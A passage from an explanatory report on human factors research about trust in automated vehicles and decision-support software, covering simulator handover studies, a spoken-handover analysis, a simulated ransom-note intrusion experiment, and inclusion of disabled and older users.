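After moving to the Department for Transport, Sharples gave a Turing Lecture on self-driving vehicles at the Royal Institution in London on 27 September 2022. In advertising the lecture, the Royal Institution said that many people were still unsure about trusting such vehicles with their lives. The University of Edinburgh's *The Turing Lectures* (2022) describes the lecture as being about how science and policy interact, including how to bring research into legislation quickly and make sure that the vehicles benefit society. Neither account mentions the signallers or the finding about understanding.

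The link is clearer in the lecture Sharples gave at the Institution of Mechanical Engineers on 11 December 2024. Flaig reports in *Automation for a safer world* that Sharples said replacing people can lead to "a loss of understanding of how a complete system works", which leaves them "out of the loop". Sharples also discussed the Kegworth air crash, in which the pilots shut down the working engine partly because of their mental model of the aircraft. Understanding is again central, but here automation can take it away from people who remain responsible for the result. Flaig's report does not connect understanding with trust or cite the rail studies. Sharples and Carolyn Griffiths, who organised the lecture, then convened 20 experts to discuss the problem. In *IMechE sets out challenges and opportunities of safe transport automation*, Sarfas summarises the group's view that safety can be assured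 only by understanding how a system reaches its decisions, but does not record which views were Sharples's.

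## What the Hub's human factors studies tested

Several of the Hub's transport studies examined how people use cars that drive themselves on some roads but must hand back control on others. They covered how far drivers trusted the car, what they did while it drove, and how well they took over. Other researchers led these studies, and none of the Hub papers described here lists Sharples as an author.

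### A week of commuting in a simulator

Nottingham's Human Factors Research Group had studied the problem before the Hub existed, in a project with the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity. In *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?*, Burnett, Large and Salanitri (2019) put 49 drivers through the same simulated 30-minute commute on five consecutive weekdays. The car had conditional automation, meaning it drove itself on a dual carriageway but the driver had to take over when asked. The researchers let drivers bring and do whatever they thought they would want to on such a journey.

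Near the end of the dual carriageway, the car gave drivers a 60-second warning to prepare to drive. On the fourth day, thick fog disabled the car's sensors halfway along the road, and drivers had ten seconds to take over.

More than 80 per cent of the drivers used a phone while the car drove, and up to a quarter read. One person slept on the Wednesday and two on the Friday. Using the automation was optional, but drivers switched it on, on average, about eight seconds after it became available.

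| Measure | Monday | Friday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of automated time spent looking at a phone, book or similar | Almost 70% | Over 80% |
| Average time to get both hands on the wheel after the 60-second warning | 16 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Average time before first looking at the road after that warning | 7 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Drivers looking at the road when they took control | 22 | 39 |
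| Drivers visibly or audibly startled by the handover | 26 | 6 |

When drivers took over on Monday, the average car swung about two metres to the left within three seconds and was still not back in its lane after ten. On Thursday and Friday the average car stayed in its lane. Drivers took over most steadily in Thursday's emergency, and Burnett and colleagues suspect that the alarm made them more alert. Thursday was also their fourth attempt, and many slowed down because of the fog. Even so, they held their lane less steadily than when they had driven by hand earlier that day.

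The car asked half the drivers simply to take control and asked the others to check for hazards first. In the fog, none of the first group checked the right-hand mirror and almost none checked the left, while over a third of the second group checked both. Drivers who also had a display showing the state of the car's sensors were ready to drive 2.1 seconds sooner than those without it. Neither the instruction to check for hazards nor the display made steering measurably steadier.

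The drivers were mainly staff and postgraduates at the university, with an average age of 32. Older drivers might need longer, and a week is too short to show what people do after a year without an emergency.

### A car that talks

Gary Burnett, who led the RAC Foundation study, later led a Hub project on spoken handovers. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Chatty Car* describes a plan to use existing data to design a humanlike voice interface that would support "the appropriate allocation of trust", especially during the transfer of control. This aim is close to calibrated trust. Before the Hub, Large, Clark and colleagues, including Burnett, had given 34 people rides in a self-driving pod with a conversational interface to test whether conversation by itself could create trust. That aim is riskier, because a pleasant voice could make people trust a bad car.

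The project page gives no results. The paper that fits the project best is *Identifying interaction types and functionality for automated vehicle virtual assistants* (Clark, Large and colleagues, 2023). It does not name Chatty Car, but it acknowledges the Hub's grant, lists Burnett as a co-author, and reanalyses recordings from an earlier Southampton experiment.

In that experiment, 20 pairs of strangers sat in a simulator with two steering wheels and a curtain between them. One person drove, playing the part of the automated car, while the other read a magazine. After a minute or two, an experimenter tapped the driver on the shoulder, and the driver had to hand over control using speech alone. The other person pressed a button when ready to take over. The pairs practised several set formats, including a checklist and a countdown, before a final round in which they could talk as they liked.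 Clark and colleagues analysed the 120 handovers from that round, coding each piece of speech into categories such as question, instruction or statement of fact. They then used a clustering method to sort the speakers into types.

| Role | Type | Share of handovers | Typical speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | Information Desk | 39.2% | Describes the road and traffic |
| Car | Supervisor | 32.5% | Says when and how to take over |
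| Car | Interrogator | 17.5% | Quizzes the driver about the surroundings |
| Car | Converser | 10.8% | Mixes all of these |
| Driver | Coordinator | 35.0% | Acknowledges and says when ready |
| Driver | Perceiver | 26.7% | Reports what is on the road |
| Driver | Inquirer | 24.2% | Asks about the road and what comes next |
| Driver | Silent Receiver | 14.2% | Says little except "ready" |

Clark and colleagues expected some types to suit each other, such as an Information Desk with an Inquirer. The three specific pairings they expected occurred in 30 of the 120 handovers, compared with about 31 if people had been paired at random. They still suggest that a car could categorise its driver and choose a voice to match. This might work, since strangers who do not pair up naturally could still do better with a suitable partner, but the experiment did not test it.

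The median handover took 13.5 seconds, a quarter took more than 22, and the longest took 72. More than half therefore took longer than the ten seconds drivers had in the Nottingham fog. Lisinska, Malcolm and Kleinman (2022) explain in *Social inclusion & autonomous vehicles* that the British government's plans for automated lane keeping, a system that steers and controls speed in a single motorway lane, also gave drivers ten seconds to respond before the car would stop itself. A full conversation would not fit into ten seconds, so the car would have to start talking earlier or say much less. Clark and colleagues recommend the Supervisor's style for urgent cases such as fog.

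People in the experiment had no time limit and had been reading for only a minute or two. A driver absorbed in a film for half an hour might need to hear more. The researchers also did not measure trust objectively, so the paper shows how people talk during a handover but not whether talking calibrates their trust.

Language models have since made it much easier to build a talking car. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram et al., 2025) reports a test-track study in which a language-model agent checked in with 40 drivers during conditional automation and drew their attention to their surroundings. The researchers used in-car video, sleepiness ratings and interviews, and drivers found the agent helpful. The study addresses the problem of drivers falling asleep, as some did in the Nottingham simulator, but in a moving car. It concerns alertness, though, and even alert drivers can trust the car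 too much.

### A ransom note on the dashboard

In *Are You Talking to Your Autonomous Car?*, an episode of the Hub's podcast, Riley lists William Payre of Coventry University for a project on trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions. *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) reports the resulting experiment, which has the clearest measurements of both trust and behaviour among these Hub projects.

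Thirty-seven people completed three 12-minute drives in a moving simulator. Each time, they drove through a copy of Coventry, joined a motorway, switched on the automation and started a word search on paper. One drive was free of faults. In another, the turn signals failed to appear on the car's displays while the car was overtaking, and nothing alerted the driver. In the third, a ransom note appeared on the touchscreen while the car was overtaking, addressing the driver by name and demanding £200 in Bitcoin. The car drove equally well in all three and never prompted anyone to take over.

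Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the drives, but behaviour changed. Nobody took over in the fault-free drive, six people did after the missing signals, and nine did after the ransom note. The difference between six and nine was not statistically significant, but significantly fewer people went back to the word search after the ransom note (24) than after the missing signals (32). One driver took over after seeing the note and crashed about four seconds later.

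Payre and colleagues conclude that the failures reduced trust, and at one point they write that ratings dropped after both, but their results do not show this. Drivers who took over gave lower ratings than drivers who did not, but they may have trusted the car less from the start. They also filled in the questionnaire after the drive, so some may have marked the car down because they had just felt the need to take over.

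The behaviour is hard to interpret too. Only one of the six who took over after the missing signals said they had noticed anything missing. The other five may have disliked the overtaking manoeuvre, although nobody took over during the same manoeuvre in the fault-free drive. A driver who did nothing after the ransom note may have trusted the car or been busy reading the screen. Payre and colleagues propose treating a return to the word search as a proxy for trust, but that behaviour is ambiguous too. They did not record word-search scores for each drive, so they could not check whether people who said they trusted the car also worked harder on the puzzle.

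The nine drivers who took over had good reason to distrust the car's computer, since they had seen a ransom note and had no way of knowing that the attacker had reached only the screen. Taking over was still dangerous, because the software was driving safely and they steered less steadily than it did.

### Where stated trust and reliance come apart

The trust people report on a questionnaire does not always match their reliance, which is how they behave. In the Nottingham study, both increased. Trust began at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, rose over the week and did not fall after the fog, while drivers looked at the road less and less. At Coventry, average trust ratings were similar but behaviour differed. The railway signallers in Sharples's earlier research rated their trust as neutral but nearly always left the software on.

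This is partly because reliance has other causes. A signaller may keep imperfect software running because it saves work, and a driver may take over out of boredom or alarm. The Nottingham researchers also invited participants to bring things to do, and Payre and colleagues told theirs to do a puzzle, so some of the apparent reliance was people following instructions.

Questionnaires can also be unreliable, because people can misjudge their own state. Nottingham drivers rated their understanding of the situation higher on Friday than on Monday, although they spent less of the automated drive looking at the road. They had learned how handovers worked and may have been rating that knowledge, which doesn't ensure that a driver will notice a hazard such as a stationary lorry.

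In a simulator, researchers can give every driver the same emergency, film the response and measure the steering without hurting anyone. But the lack of danger limits what the results mean, since people may read a book in a simulated car when they would watch a real one closely on a motorway. The Nottingham and Coventry experiments also have a more basic limit, because neither compared a car that drove well with one that drove badly. They could show whether trust rose, fell or stayed the same, but not whether it was calibrated to how well the car drove. To test that, researchers need to vary the quality of the automation and see whether trust changes with it.

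Recordings from real roads avoid some of this. *The Moment That The Driver Takes Over*, by Song and Shangguan, examined YouTube videos of people using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software. Drivers continuously watched how the car moved and took over when they judged that it was heading for trouble. They did so without being asked, whereas most handovers in the Nottingham study began with a request. But people who post videos of their own driving are probably not typical drivers, and researchers cannot repeat the same emergency for each of them.

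### Well-being, and who can use the car

The Hub's Inclusive Autonomous Vehicles project studied whether people's worries change with the amount of control they give up. The University of Southampton's *Inclusive autonomous vehicles* lists Paurav Shukla, a professor of marketing, as lead researcher. In another podcast episode, *Am I Safe in an Autonomous Vehicle?*, Riley says Mohammad Naiseh worked on the project as a research fellow.

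Two papers probably came out of the project. Naiseh and Shukla (2023), in *The well-being of Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) users under uncertain situations*, report four studies in which people's well-being fell significantly as the level of automation rose. In more uncertain driving situations, however, people felt calmer and more relaxed at higher levels of automation than at lower ones. This may be because a partly automated car leaves the driver unsure who is in charge when driving gets difficult. A passenger could still feel calm without trusting the car, because there is nothing left for them to do.

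The other paper, *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, is a literature review, so it includes no new user tests. Naiseh, Clark and colleagues (2024) mapped published research and found three main clusters: how people behave with the vehicles, whether they accept them, and how to model people and automation working together. The paper acknowledges the Hub's grant.

At a workshop that King's College London held for the Hub in June 2022, civil servants, manufacturers, academics and charities discussed who the cars would exclude, a question neither paper answers. Lisinska and colleagues report that some people, including neurodivergent people and those with hidden or temporary disabilities, might need longer to respond to a request to take over. However, giving everyone more time could cause accidents if the car cannot cope in the meantime. A car that must be able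 to hand back control is also of little use to somebody who is not allowed to drive. The government's proposals would have let people watch television on a built-in screen but not use a phone, which most of the Nottingham drivers chose to do.

Later work has looked more directly at these groups. Mosaferchi and Naddeo (2026) reviewed research on older people, people with physical disabilities and pregnant women, and found that acceptance was a main issue for all three. Cognitive and physical limitations affected older people's trust in the vehicles and willingness to use them, while people with physical disabilities stressed practical matters such as securing a wheelchair. Even a car that drives perfectly could be unsafe for a wheelchair user if the wheelchair isn't secured. TRL's *The impact of automated transport on disabled people* concentrates on fully automated vehicles, which never need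 a human driver. Its researchers combined focus groups and a survey with trials of two existing automated services. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, TRL warned that automated transport could repeat or worsen the barriers disabled people already face.

### Trust in a treatment decision

The Hub also funded healthcare research at Nottingham, led by Liz Dowthwaite. Horizon Digital Economy Research's page *Trustworthy autonomous systems to support healthcare experiences* describes two settings, choosing treatment for oesophageal cancer in a clinic and monitoring general health at home. The project was to study how trust and personal values affect patients, carers and health professionals when software contributes to a decision. The page gives the project's aims but no findings. A stand at the UKRI TAS Hub's 2024 showcase presented a decision support tool for oesophageal cancer patients,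 but the showcase programme does not link it to Dowthwaite's project.

Reliance on software is harder to observe in treatment decisions than in a car. A doctor may follow the software's advice because it agrees with what they already thought, and a patient may accept it because they trust the doctor. Months may pass before anyone knows whether the treatment worked, and even then nobody can see how the patient would have done on the alternative.
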